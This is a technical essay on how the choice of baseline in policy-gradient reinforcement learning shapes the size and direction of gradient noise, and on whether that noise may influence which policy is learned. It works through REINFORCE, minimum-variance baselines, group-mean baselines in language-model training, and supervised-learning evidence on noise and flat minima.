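# How gradient noise from the choice of baseline may affect which policy is learned

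## Policy gradients, baselines and the question about noise

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a person or a program scores the outcome, and the training algorithm makes well-scored actions more likely. Policy-gradient methods do this directly by estimating, from a sample of actions, which small change to the system's parameters would raise its average reward, and then making that change. The estimate depends on which actions were sampled, so it has random error, called gradient noise. The usual remedy is to subtract a number, called a baseline, from each reward before computing the update. This leaves the average update unchanged and affects only how much individual updates vary around it.

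People mostly choose a baseline to speed up learning, but there is some reason to suspect that it has another effect. In supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, researchers have found signs that random error in the updates steers training towards some solutions and away from others. If the same thing happens in reinforcement learning, the choice of baseline also helps determine which policy is learned.

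### The REINFORCE update

A policy assigns a probability to each available action, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The aim is to find parameters that maximize the expected reward, $J(\theta)$.

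The awkward part is that a reward is just a number arriving from outside, with no formula to differentiate. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to manage without one. After sampling an action $a$ and receiving a reward $r$, the algorithm changes the parameters by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

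Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $b$ is the baseline. The last factor is the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. Moving along the score makes that action more probable, so a reward above the baseline reinforces the action and a reward below it makes the action less probable. Williams named the rule REINFORCE, an acronym for the formula written in words, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility".

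Why does $b$ not distort the result? Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented in 2001, give a proof that fits in three lines. The baseline contributes $-b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ to the update, and up to sign the average of that term is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = b\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

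$$= b\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

$$= b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities sum to one for any parameters, so the gradient of the sum is zero. The only condition is that $b$ must not depend on the sampled action, so that it can be factored out of the sum. It may depend on the state.

In a simple example, a policy chooses between action A, with reward 1, and action B, with reward 0. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of A through the logistic function. When both actions have probability 0.5, the score is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

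| Baseline | Update after A | Update after B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 22.6 |

The updates leave out the step size. The average update is the same in all three rows, but the single updates are very different. With a baseline of 10, sampling the *good* action makes it less likely, and the average is still right only because sampling B produces a slightly larger update in the other direction.

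### Which number to subtract

The natural choice of baseline is the value of the state, $V(s)$, which is the expected reward from that state under the current policy. This is called a value baseline. Subtracting it from the raw reward gives an estimate of the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. A mediocre reward therefore gives a positive estimate in a state where the expected reward was low, and a negative one where it was high. Nobody knows $V$ exactly in a large problem, so many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict it.

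The value baseline is usually not the one with the least noise. *ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) points out that it may not even be less noisy than using no baseline. The two-action policy above is an example once A's probability rises to 0.9. The value baseline is then 0.9, and the variance of the update is 0.058, sixty-four times the 0.0009 obtained with no baseline. The variance is higher because, with the value baseline, the policy makes a large update on the rare occasions when it samples B. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) reports that the value baseline usually comes close to the minimum-variance baseline in practice, but also gives cases where the value baseline is arbitrarily worse.

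Much of the field has stopped training a critic alongside the large language model because doing so is expensive. Instead, the algorithm samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from the reward of each. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) describes this group-mean baseline as the most commonly used choice when a program can check the answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, gives a simple example. A model attempts a maths question four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the tokens in the right answers get an advantage of +0.5 and those in the wrong answers get −0.5. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm of this type, also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Pan and colleagues leave out that division because it can bias the gradient.

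The group mean breaks the condition in the proof, because each response's own reward is part of the average that the algorithm subtracts from it, but the effect is trivial. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, compare the group mean with a leave-one-out baseline, which averages only the *other* responses and so satisfies the condition. For a group of $G$ responses, the group-mean estimate is $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out estimate, and a slightly larger step size makes up for the difference. In the example, a right answer has a leave-one-out baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of 2/3, and three quarters of that is the 0.5 that the group mean gives. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) derives the same shrinkage.

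A less trivial exception arises in large training systems, where the software that generates responses and the software that updates the parameters often implement slightly different policies, sometimes because one copy is a few updates old. Engineers correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, and they commonly clip or truncate the ratio so that a few samples cannot dominate. Han and Hu show that once the ratio is clipped, the weighted score no longer averages to zero. Adding a constant to every reward then changes the expected update. A baseline in such a system may change the direction of training as well as its noise, and an experiment that compares baselines under clipping can confuse the two effects.

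### Variance as a penalty

The standard account of what gradient noise does comes from optimization theory. Suppose $J$ is smooth, in the sense that its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in parameter space. Then a step $\Delta$ gains at least $\nabla J \cdot \Delta - \tfrac{L}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$: the slope at the starting point, less an allowance for how far the surface could bend away. Substitute $\Delta = \alpha g_t$, where $g_t$ is an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and average over the sampling. The mean squared length of $g_t$ is the squared length of its mean plus its variance, which gives

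$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{t+1})] - J(\theta_t) \;\ge\; \left(\alpha - \tfrac{L\alpha^2}{2}\right)\lVert\mathbb{E}[g_t]\rVert^2 \;-\; \tfrac{L\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[g_t].$$

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) quotes the bound in this form. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) gives the argument behind it, written for minimizing a loss. Variance appears once in the bound, with a minus sign, and Chung and colleagues write that it "can be viewed as a penalty".

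With the step size that maximizes the right-hand side, the guaranteed gain is $\lVert\nabla J\rVert^4 / \left(2L(\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Var}[g_t])\right)$. If the variance is nine times the squared gradient norm, the best step size and the guaranteed gain are both a tenth of what they would be without noise. A baseline that removed all of that noise would therefore increase the guaranteed gain tenfold.

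The variance in this bound is a single number, summed over all parameters, so two estimators with the same total variance get the same bound even if their noise points in completely different directions. The bound also covers only one step from the current policy. It has no term for which peak the policy eventually climbs when the surface has several.

When Williams introduced the algorithm, he acknowledged that his theorem gave no basis for preferring one baseline to another, but reported that in simulations the choice could make "a big difference in qualitative behavior" as well as in speed. He also conjectured that the baseline affects how likely training is to end at a local maximum of expected reward rather than at a worse point where the policy has stopped varying its actions. Chung and colleagues went further in *Beyond Variance Reduction*, whose published abstract calls the standard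 view "too limited" for reinforcement learning.

### The rival conjecture

Two policies can earn exactly the same reward when one is at the top of a broad peak and the other is at the top of a narrow one. Near the top of each peak, reward falls by half the curvature times the squared distance from the top. If the curvatures are 1 and 100, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the parameters reduces reward by an average of 0.005 on the broad peak and 0.5 on the narrow one. The broad peak is flat, in the loose sense that small changes to the parameters barely change the objective, and the narrow peak is sharp.

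Noise in training constantly moves the parameters, so training presumably has trouble staying on a narrow peak and settles more readily on a broad one. This tendency doesn't come from the objective, since both peaks are equally high. When a training procedure is biased toward some solutions for reasons outside the objective, researchers call this implicit regularization.

The guess comes from supervised learning, where the setup is the same except that training minimizes a loss, so it looks for valleys instead of peaks. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes the role of noise in finding flat minima as a widely observed empirical fact. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) notes that noise can keep the parameters drifting among equally good minima and so affect which of them training approaches. People care about flatness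 because it is associated with generalization, meaning a small gap between performance on the training data and on new data from the same source. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies that association to the training of language models.

If gradient noise favours flat policies, then a good baseline, which reduces that noise, may also weaken the preference for flat policies. Training would be faster, but the learned policy might be a little sharper. A poor baseline could therefore have a useful side effect, because the noise it leaves in the gradient would favour flatter policies.

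Nobody appears to have tested this in full, although parts of the experiment would take little compute. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports language-model training runs that used a constant as the baseline instead of the group mean. With a constant of 0, only correct answers produce an update, and with a constant of 1, only incorrect ones do. Both versions solved about as many problems at the first attempt as the standard method, and generalized similarly. This is mild evidence against a large effect, but the experiment studied how the choice of baseline influences generalization, and different policies can get similar scores.

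### Three claims that look alike

"Noise matters for training" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often gets passed off as evidence for another.

It can mean that noise changes the **speed** of learning. The one-step bound describes this effect, hardly anyone disputes it, and an ordinary learning curve can show it.

It can mean that noise changes **which optimum training reaches**, so that two runs end with different policies. Showing this requires many runs, each continued until it has stopped improving, because a slow run cut short looks just like a run that reached a different optimum.

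It can also mean that noise changes **which internal computation produces the same behaviour**. Suppose an agent learns to leave mazes in which the exit is always next to a green door. One network might learn to look for the exit and another for the green door. Both take the same actions in every training maze and earn the same reward, so their learning curves and final scores won't distinguish them. To tell them apart, someone has to move the door away from the exit or look inside the network.

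Learning speed and the learned policy can vary independently. A noisier run can take ten times as long and still arrive at the same policy, and two equally fast runs can converge to different local optima. The conjecture about baselines is most interesting, but also hardest to check, as a claim about the policy's internal computation.

For the choice of baseline to affect which policy is learned through gradient noise, three conditions must hold, and each can fail independently. First, the baseline must change the noise enough to matter. However, the value baseline sometimes increases the noise, large batches average most of it away under any baseline, and no baseline affects the noise that comes from which prompts are sampled into the batch. Second, the noise must influence which solution is learned. The evidence that it does comes mainly from networks trained on fixed datasets, whereas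 a policy generates its own data, so an error in one update changes the data it learns from later. Third, the selected solution must differ from the alternatives in something other than its geometry. In the maze problem, a flat solution could head for either the exit or the green door.

Chung and colleagues found baselines with identical gradient variance that lead to different policies, so a baseline can change the outcome in a way unrelated to the amount of noise. A clear difference between the policies that two baselines produce would therefore not prove the conjecture.

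## How a baseline sets the size and shape of gradient noise

The choice of baseline affects both the total size of the gradient noise, which enters the one-step bound, and its shape, which is how the noise varies across directions in parameter space. Noise can be large along one combination of parameters and absent along another. This matters for the conjecture about flat policies because noise can only push the parameters in directions where it is present.

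### Noise in a single sample

Suppose the policy samples an action in some state and receives a total reward $R$. Let $u$ stand for the score, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The sampled gradient is $(R-b)\,u$, and its expectation is the true gradient $g$ whatever the baseline. The noise covariance is the expected outer product of the sampled gradient with itself, minus the outer product of $g$ with itself:

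$$C(b) = \mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)^2\,uu^\top\right] - gg^\top.$$

The matrix $uu^\top$ contains the product of every pair of components of $u$, so the diagonal entries of $C(b)$ are the variances of the updates to each parameter, and the other entries are the covariances between errors in different parameters. The variance of the update along a unit vector $d$ is $d^\top C(b)\,d$.

Expanding the square shows where the baseline comes in:

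$$C(b) = \mathbb{E}[R^2uu^\top] - 2b\,\mathbb{E}[R\,uu^\top] + b^2F - gg^\top, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}[uu^\top].$$

$F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to a small step in each direction of parameter space.

The variance in the one-step bound is the trace of $C(b)$, the sum of its diagonal. Since the trace of $uu^\top$ is $\lVert u\rVert^2$, the total is a quadratic function of $b$:

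$$\operatorname{tr} C(b) = \mathbb{E}[R^2\lVert u\rVert^2] - 2b\,\mathbb{E}[R\lVert u\rVert^2] + b^2\,\mathbb{E}[\lVert u\rVert^2] - \lVert g\rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum-variance baseline,

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\lVert u\rVert^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\lVert u\rVert^2]}, \qquad \operatorname{tr} C(b) = \operatorname{tr} C(b^*) + (b-b^*)^2\,\mathbb{E}[\lVert u\rVert^2].$$

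So $b^*$ is an average reward in which actions with long scores count for more. The value baseline is the ordinary average. Chung and colleagues write the gap between them as

$$V(s) - b^* = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R, \lVert u\rVert^2)}{\mathbb{E}[\lVert u\rVert^2]},$$

which is zero only if reward and squared score length are uncorrelated. They expect the covariance to turn negative during training, because the policy makes good actions probable and probable actions tend to have short scores. The value baseline then lies above $b^*$.

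The best baseline is harder to compute in a task with many steps. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* derives it for a gradient summed over steps. The numerator of the formula contains the inner product between one step's score and the whole gradient estimate, so the best baseline at one step depends on what happens at the others.

For language models, $b^*$ can be approximated with little computation. *V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, OPO, that averages the rewards, weighting each by the length of its response. This average approximates $b^*$ if the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size, because the squared norm of a response's score then grows in proportion to its number of tokens. If a right answer with reward 1 has 200 tokens and a wrong one with reward 0 has 800, the ordinary mean reward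 is 0.5 and the length-weighted mean is 0.2.

### When the usual baseline adds noise

The two-action policy from the introduction, with rewards of 1 and 0, shows how much the two baselines can differ. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing the better action. The score is $1-p$ for the better action and $-p$ for the worse. With baseline $b$, the sampled gradient is therefore $(1-b)(1-p)$ with probability $p$, and $bp$ with probability $1-p$.

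The mean is $p(1-b)(1-p) + (1-p)bp = p(1-p)$, and $b$ drops out as it should. The two possible updates differ by $1-p-b$. A quantity that takes two values with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference, so here the variance is

$$p(1-p)(1-p-b)^2.$$

It vanishes at $b = 1-p$, where both updates are equal.

| Probability of the better action | No baseline | Value baseline, $b=p$ | $b=1-p$ |
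|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0729 | 0.0576 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.0576 | 0 |

When the probability $p$ of choosing the better action exceeds 2/3, the value baseline is noisier than no baseline. At $p = 0.9$, the squared score is 0.01 for the better action and 0.81 for the worse one. Weighted by probability, the worse action contributes nine tenths of the average squared score. The minimum-variance baseline is therefore 0.1, close to the worse action's reward of 0, while the value baseline is 0.9.

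Using no baseline does well here partly by luck, because the worse action happens to have a reward of 0. If the rewards were 2 and 1 instead, the gap between the actions and the true gradient would stay the same, but the best baseline at $p = 0.9$ would be 1.1. Using no baseline would then give a variance of 0.109, nearly twice that of the value baseline. Using no baseline is the same as using a baseline of zero, and whether zero is a good choice depends on how the task's rewards were chosen.

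Papers on language-model training sometimes wrongly claim that the value baseline minimizes variance. Zhang and colleagues call the variance under this baseline the theoretical minimum. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) also describes it as the variance-minimizing choice. The two-action policy is a counterexample to both statements.

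### The shape of the noise

With one parameter, noise has only a size. With more, each direction has its own best baseline. Along a unit vector $d$ the variance is smallest at $\mathbb{E}[R(d\cdot u)^2]/\mathbb{E}[(d\cdot u)^2]$, and one number can't be right for every direction at once. Comparing a baseline $b$ with $b^*$ gives

$$C(b) - C(b^*) = (b-b^*)^2F + 2(b-b^*)\left(b^*F - \mathbb{E}[R\,uu^\top]\right).$$

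The squared term adds noise in proportion to the Fisher information, so most of that noise is in the directions where the policy is most sensitive. The matrix in the last bracket has zero trace by the definition of $b^*$, so the term containing it moves noise between directions without changing the total. This term changes sign when $b$ crosses $b^*$.

Take a policy with three actions and one parameter for each, whose probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the parameters. All three actions currently have probability 1/3. Actions A and B pay 1 and action C pays 0. One direction in parameter space raises A at the expense of B, and another raises A and B together at the expense of C. The variances are:

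| Baseline | A against B | A and B against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.037 | 0.370 |
| 1/3 | 0.148 | 0 | 0.148 |
| 2/3 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.148 | 0.148 |

The minimum-variance baseline is 2/3. Baselines of 1/3 and 1 have exactly the same total variance and nothing else in common. With a baseline of 1, sampling A or B produces no update, and sampling C lowers C's probability, so all the noise concerns how fast the policy abandons C. With 1/3, all the noise falls on the choice between A and B, which pay the same. (Chung and colleagues built their equal-variance pairs by moving the same distance above and below $b^*$.)

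If the conjecture is right that noise determines which of several equally good policies is learned, the column for A against B matters most. A baseline can sharply cut total variance and still leave plenty of noise in that column. It can also remove the noise from that column without removing much of it elsewhere.

The example has a third direction, in which all three parameters rise together. Moving in this direction changes no action's probability, so every score has zero component along it and the noise there is zero under every baseline. Likewise, in any network, if a step in some direction leaves all action probabilities unchanged in the states the policy visits, policy-gradient noise has no component in that direction. This constrains the version of the conjecture that concerns internal computation, because under plain gradient steps noise can't directly move a network from one internal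 computation to another along a path where its behaviour in training stays exactly the same. The noise would have to act through small changes in behaviour along the way.

### Where the noise comes from

So far the state was fixed. In real training the state varies too, and chance often affects the reward after the action. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, split the variance by source. In the notation used here, with $g_s$ for the true gradient in state $s$, the total is

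$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid s,a)\,\lVert u\rVert^2\right]}_{\text{later returns}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\left[\operatorname{Var}_{a}\left((Q(s,a)-b(s))\,u\right)\right]}_{\text{actions}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_s(g_s)}_{\text{states}}.$$

The later-returns term exists because the same action in the same state can lead to different rewards. The action term exists because the algorithm tries only some of the possible actions, and the state term exists because it visits only some of the states. The baseline appears only in the action term.

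A state-dependent baseline can shrink the action term but usually can't remove it, because it uses the same number for every action and every direction in a given state. Some researchers let the baseline also depend on the action, and add a correction to keep the average update unchanged. The action term vanishes if the baseline is $Q(s,a)$ itself. Several papers had reported large gains from learned versions of this idea.

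Tucker and colleagues measured the terms to see how much an action-dependent baseline could help. The state term was small throughout. In a simple task of steering a point in two dimensions, the action term was much the largest when there was no baseline. The value baseline reduced it to far below the later-returns term, and an ideal action-dependent baseline would have removed only that small remainder. On Humanoid, a simulated walking body, the later-returns term was again the largest. Reducing it with learned predictions of future reward left more room, in principle, for an action-dependent baseline to help. In practice, the learned action-dependent baseline was about as noisy as the learned state-dependent one, and both were much noisier than the exact versions.

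The team found that the published code for three of the earlier papers included implementation details that departed from the unbiased methods described in the text. These details introduced bias in exchange for lower variance, and the reported gains depended on them. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone comparing baselines, because code that was supposed to change only the noise also changed the expected update.

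In language-model training, the noise divides a little differently, depending on what counts as an action. If a whole response counts as one action and a program grades it the same way every time, there is no later-returns term, so all the noise within a prompt is action noise, which a baseline can affect. If each token counts as an action, much of the uncertainty about the reward comes from tokens still to be written, and a baseline set at the current token can't remove it. Both ways of counting give the same update.

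The prompts play the part of states. For a batch of $m$ prompts with $G$ responses each, and a fixed baseline for each prompt, the variance of the average gradient is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\text{prompt term} + \frac{\text{within-prompt term}}{G}\right).$$

Suppose the within-prompt term is ten times the prompt term, and a better baseline halves the within-prompt term. This reduces total variance by 45% with one response per prompt, but by less than 5% with a hundred, because averaging over the responses has already removed most of the within-prompt variance.

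### Measurements in language models

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures gradient variance directly. The algorithm it introduces, MaxRL, averages the log-probability gradients of the correct responses and subtracts the average over the whole group. This is equivalent to using the group-mean baseline and dividing the result by the success rate. The researchers first generated a pool of 512 responses for each of 16 prompts in two sets of maths problems, and 1,024 for each of 256 prompts in a maze task. They then drew batches of 4 to 128 responses per prompt from the pool and computed how much the gradient varied between batches.

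The baseline lowered the variance in every task and at every number of responses. The gap between the two variance curves was largest with few responses and had nearly closed at the largest counts. It narrowed partly because more responses divide both variances by roughly the same factor, which shrinks the absolute gap even if the baseline still removes the same fraction of the noise. The batches also seem to reuse the same prompts, in which case the measurement leaves out the prompt term, and each variance estimate came from only four batches. The result is good evidence that the group mean reduces noise in these tasks, despite the counterexample with two actions, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is in a full training run.

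A baseline estimated from a handful of responses is itself noisy. Zhang and colleagues bound the cost of this. If $b$ is an estimate of the value baseline, then

$$\operatorname{tr} C(b) \le \operatorname{tr} C(V) + \mathbb{E}[\lVert u\rVert^2]\cdot\mathrm{MSE}(b) + L\,\lvert\mathrm{Bias}(b)\rvert,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of the estimate and $L$ is a constant. The expected squared score is very large in a network with billions of parameters, so small errors in the baseline can add a lot of variance. If score length is unrelated to reward and noise dominates the gradient, averaging the $G-1$ other responses adds roughly $1/(G-1)$ to the noise that an exact value baseline would leave. That is a third for groups of four and a fifteenth for groups of sixteen.

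The claim about minimum variance fails because of the last term in the bound. Before the proof takes absolute values, this term is $2\operatorname{Cov}(R,\lVert u\rVert^2)$ times the amount by which $b$ falls short of the value baseline. It can be negative, so a biased estimate of the value can give a less noisy gradient than an exact one. For the two-action policy at $p = 0.9$ with $b = 0.1$, the three contributions are 0.0576, 0.0576 and −0.1152, which sum to zero. The bound makes the last contribution positive and gives 0.23. It is still valid, but it can't show which baseline is best.

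Zhang and colleagues use the bound to justify mixing the group mean with a prediction from a separate, frozen model. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems this way, the gradient norm was lower and steadier than with GRPO using sixteen responses per prompt. They interpret this as less noise, but the norm also includes the true gradient. Their GRPO runs also penalised drift from the original model, while the other runs didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

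Evidence about shape is more indirect. *SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the gradients of individual responses during GRPO training and found that they lie mostly in a few directions. It measured this with the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between responses' gradients. The ratio equals the number of responses if all the gradients are orthogonal and equally long, and 1 if they all lie on a line. Apart from zeros, these are also the eigenvalues of the gradients' average outer product, which is nearly a sample estimate of $F$, except that GRPO divides each gradient by the response's length. A low ratio therefore suggests that $F$ is concentrated in a few directions, and that the extra noise from a badly chosen baseline would be too. The ratio stayed low across several model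 families and on programming tasks as well as maths.

They also measured how much the responses' updates cancel, by dividing the squared length of their sum by the sum of their squared lengths. This ratio is about 1 when the updates are unrelated and lower when they oppose each other. Late in training, the ratio for a 7-billion-parameter model was 0.31 under GRPO and 0.82 under DAPO, a variant that, among other changes, skips prompts whose responses all receive the same grade. Both algorithms subtract the group mean, so subtracting it can't explain the difference.

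Chang and colleagues regard the cancellation as wasted learning signal and think it explains why going from 2 to 256 responses per prompt brings diminishing returns. But part of the cancellation is harmless. Subtracting the group mean removes the average reward times the average score from the update. Apart from the slight shrinkage described earlier, that product is pure noise, since it pushes all the sampled responses up together whether they were right or wrong. Cancellation among the remaining differences would matter, but a single ratio can't separate the two kinds. The measurements also use only gradients from the model's output layer. On smaller models, where the team could compute the full gradients, the similarities between responses based on the output layer had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those based on the full gradients.

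Mishra and colleagues report an even stronger concentration. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths with two, four and eight responses per prompt, and each time found an effective rank of about 2 in the layers they tracked, which is the maximum for groups of two. They attribute the low rank in larger groups to advantages summing to zero within a group, but this doesn't follow, because multiplying independent vectors by non-zero numbers leaves them independent, whatever the numbers add up to. Unequal advantages explain some of the low rank. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 7/8 and the others' are each −1/8. Even if the scores were orthogonal and of equal length, the effective rank by their formula would then be 3.5 instead of 8.

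None of these measurements compares the directions of the noise under two baselines for the same policy. That comparison would take fairly little compute with a stored pool like the one for MaxRL, because the scores don't depend on the baseline and the researchers would only have to reweight them.

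## How gradient noise selects solutions in supervised training

In supervised learning, gradient noise comes from the choice of training examples. In each pass through the training set, called an epoch, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) divides the set into small random batches and takes one step on each, using the batch's average gradient in place of the gradient over the whole set. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so researchers can adjust the noise by changing the batch size, and much of the early evidence came from doing this.

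### The large-batch experiments

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing a tenth of the training set. They ran each version from five random starting points until the loss stopped improving. The results of four of the six comparisons follow.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
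|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Training accuracy was almost the same for both batch sizes. Sharpness is based on the highest loss found in a tiny box around the solution. A value of 925 means that a loss near zero rises to about 9 inside the box, and 8.7 means that it rises to about 0.09. The large-batch solutions were steep in only a few directions, roughly 5% of the space.

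Keskar and colleagues concluded that noise pushes the parameters out of narrow valleys and leaves them in wide ones. The experiment is suggestive, but batch size affects more than noise. Training with large batches takes far fewer steps per epoch, and a step size that suits small batches may not suit large ones. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) argued that much of the gap in accuracy came from too little training. Knowing how noise could favor some solutions over others helps separate these explanations.

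### Why noisy steps can't settle in a sharp valley

Suppose a model with one parameter fits every training example exactly at $\theta = 0$, and example $i$ contributes a loss of $\tfrac12 h_i\theta^2$ nearby. Let $h$ be the average of the curvatures $h_i$. A gradient step on the full training set with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\alpha h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\alpha$, every step overshoots and lands farther from the solution than it started, so training can't settle there even without noise.

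With random batches of size $B$, the curvature varies from step to step. On average, each step multiplies $\theta^2$ by

$$(1-\alpha h)^2 + \frac{\alpha^2 s^2}{B},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of $h_i$ across examples. This factor is below 1 only if $h + s^2/(hB) < 2/\alpha$, so noise lowers the limit on curvature. If half the examples have curvature $2h$ and the other half have none, training on one example at a time halves the limit, from $2/\alpha$ to $1/\alpha$. There is no noise at the solution itself, because every example's gradient is zero there. But a slight displacement brings the noise back, and if the valley is too sharp, the noise increases the displacement.

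This is called linear stability because it approximates the gradient near the solution as linear in the displacement. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (Wu, Wang and Su, 2022) extended the analysis to many parameters. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures in different directions. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of single-example gradients, so the gradient of a batch of $B$ examples has noise covariance $\Sigma/B$. Near the solution, noise alone makes the expected loss after one step at least $\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2B}\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)$.

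The result therefore depends on whether the noise points in the directions of high curvature. Wu and colleagues measured this with

$$\mu = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{2\mathcal{L}\,\lVert H\rVert_F^2},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the current loss and $\lVert H\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared curvatures. Substituting this into the lower bound gives $\alpha^2\mu\lVert H\rVert_F^2/B$ times the current loss. If that factor is greater than 1, the expected loss grows at every step and the parameters leave the valley exponentially fast. So if $\mu$ is always at least $\mu_0$, SGD can settle only where

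$$\lVert H\rVert_F \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{B}{\mu_0}}.$$

In a valley with 100 curved directions, each with curvature $1/\alpha$, full-batch training is stable because stability only requires the largest curvature to be below $2/\alpha$. The square root of the sum of their squares is $10/\alpha$, so if $\mu_0 = 1$, SGD can't settle there with a batch smaller than 100.

In the convolutional networks tested, $\mu$ stayed close to 1 as the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold. Noise aligns with curvature because both depend on how strongly the model's outputs respond to its parameters. A badly chosen baseline adds noise in proportion to the Fisher information matrix, which also depends on this sensitivity, but the curvature of expected reward need not follow that matrix.

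The theorem assumes a squared-error loss and a model that fits its training data exactly. It also only rules out valleys. If several satisfy the condition, stability doesn't determine which one training reaches.

### A penalty that comes from finite steps

Noise can also affect the parameters' path long before they reach the floor of a valley in the loss. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) showed that SGD with small steps follows, on average, the path of continuous gradient descent on a slightly different loss.

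Two batches are enough to see why. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be their gradients at the starting point, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ their Hessians. A step on batch 1 moves the parameters by $-\alpha g_1$, which changes the gradient of batch 2 to about $g_2 - \alpha H_2g_1$. The total movement after both steps is $-\alpha(g_1+g_2) + \alpha^2H_2g_1$. Averaged over the two possible orders, the second-order part is

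$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left(H_2g_1 + H_1g_2\right).$$

If the two steps are replaced with many tiny ones on the average loss, for the same total step size, the second-order part becomes $\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}(H_1+H_2)(g_1+g_2)$, which also contains $H_1g_1$ and $H_2g_2$. SGD lacks these terms because it computes each batch's gradient before taking that batch's step. Since $H_kg_k$ is half the gradient of $\lVert g_k\rVert^2$, omitting the terms has the same effect as pushing the parameters towards smaller batch gradients.

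For $m$ batches per epoch, with $\mathcal{L}_k$ the loss on batch $k$, the modified loss is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_k(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

The penalty is the sum of $\tfrac{\alpha}{4}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2$, which full-batch training also has, and a part due to differences between batches. The second part is approximately $\tfrac{\alpha}{4B}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma(\theta)$ when averaged over random ways of forming the batches, if the training set is much larger than a batch. In the one-step bound, total variance only reduces the guaranteed improvement, but here it also makes training drift towards parameters where the gradients of different examples are more similar.

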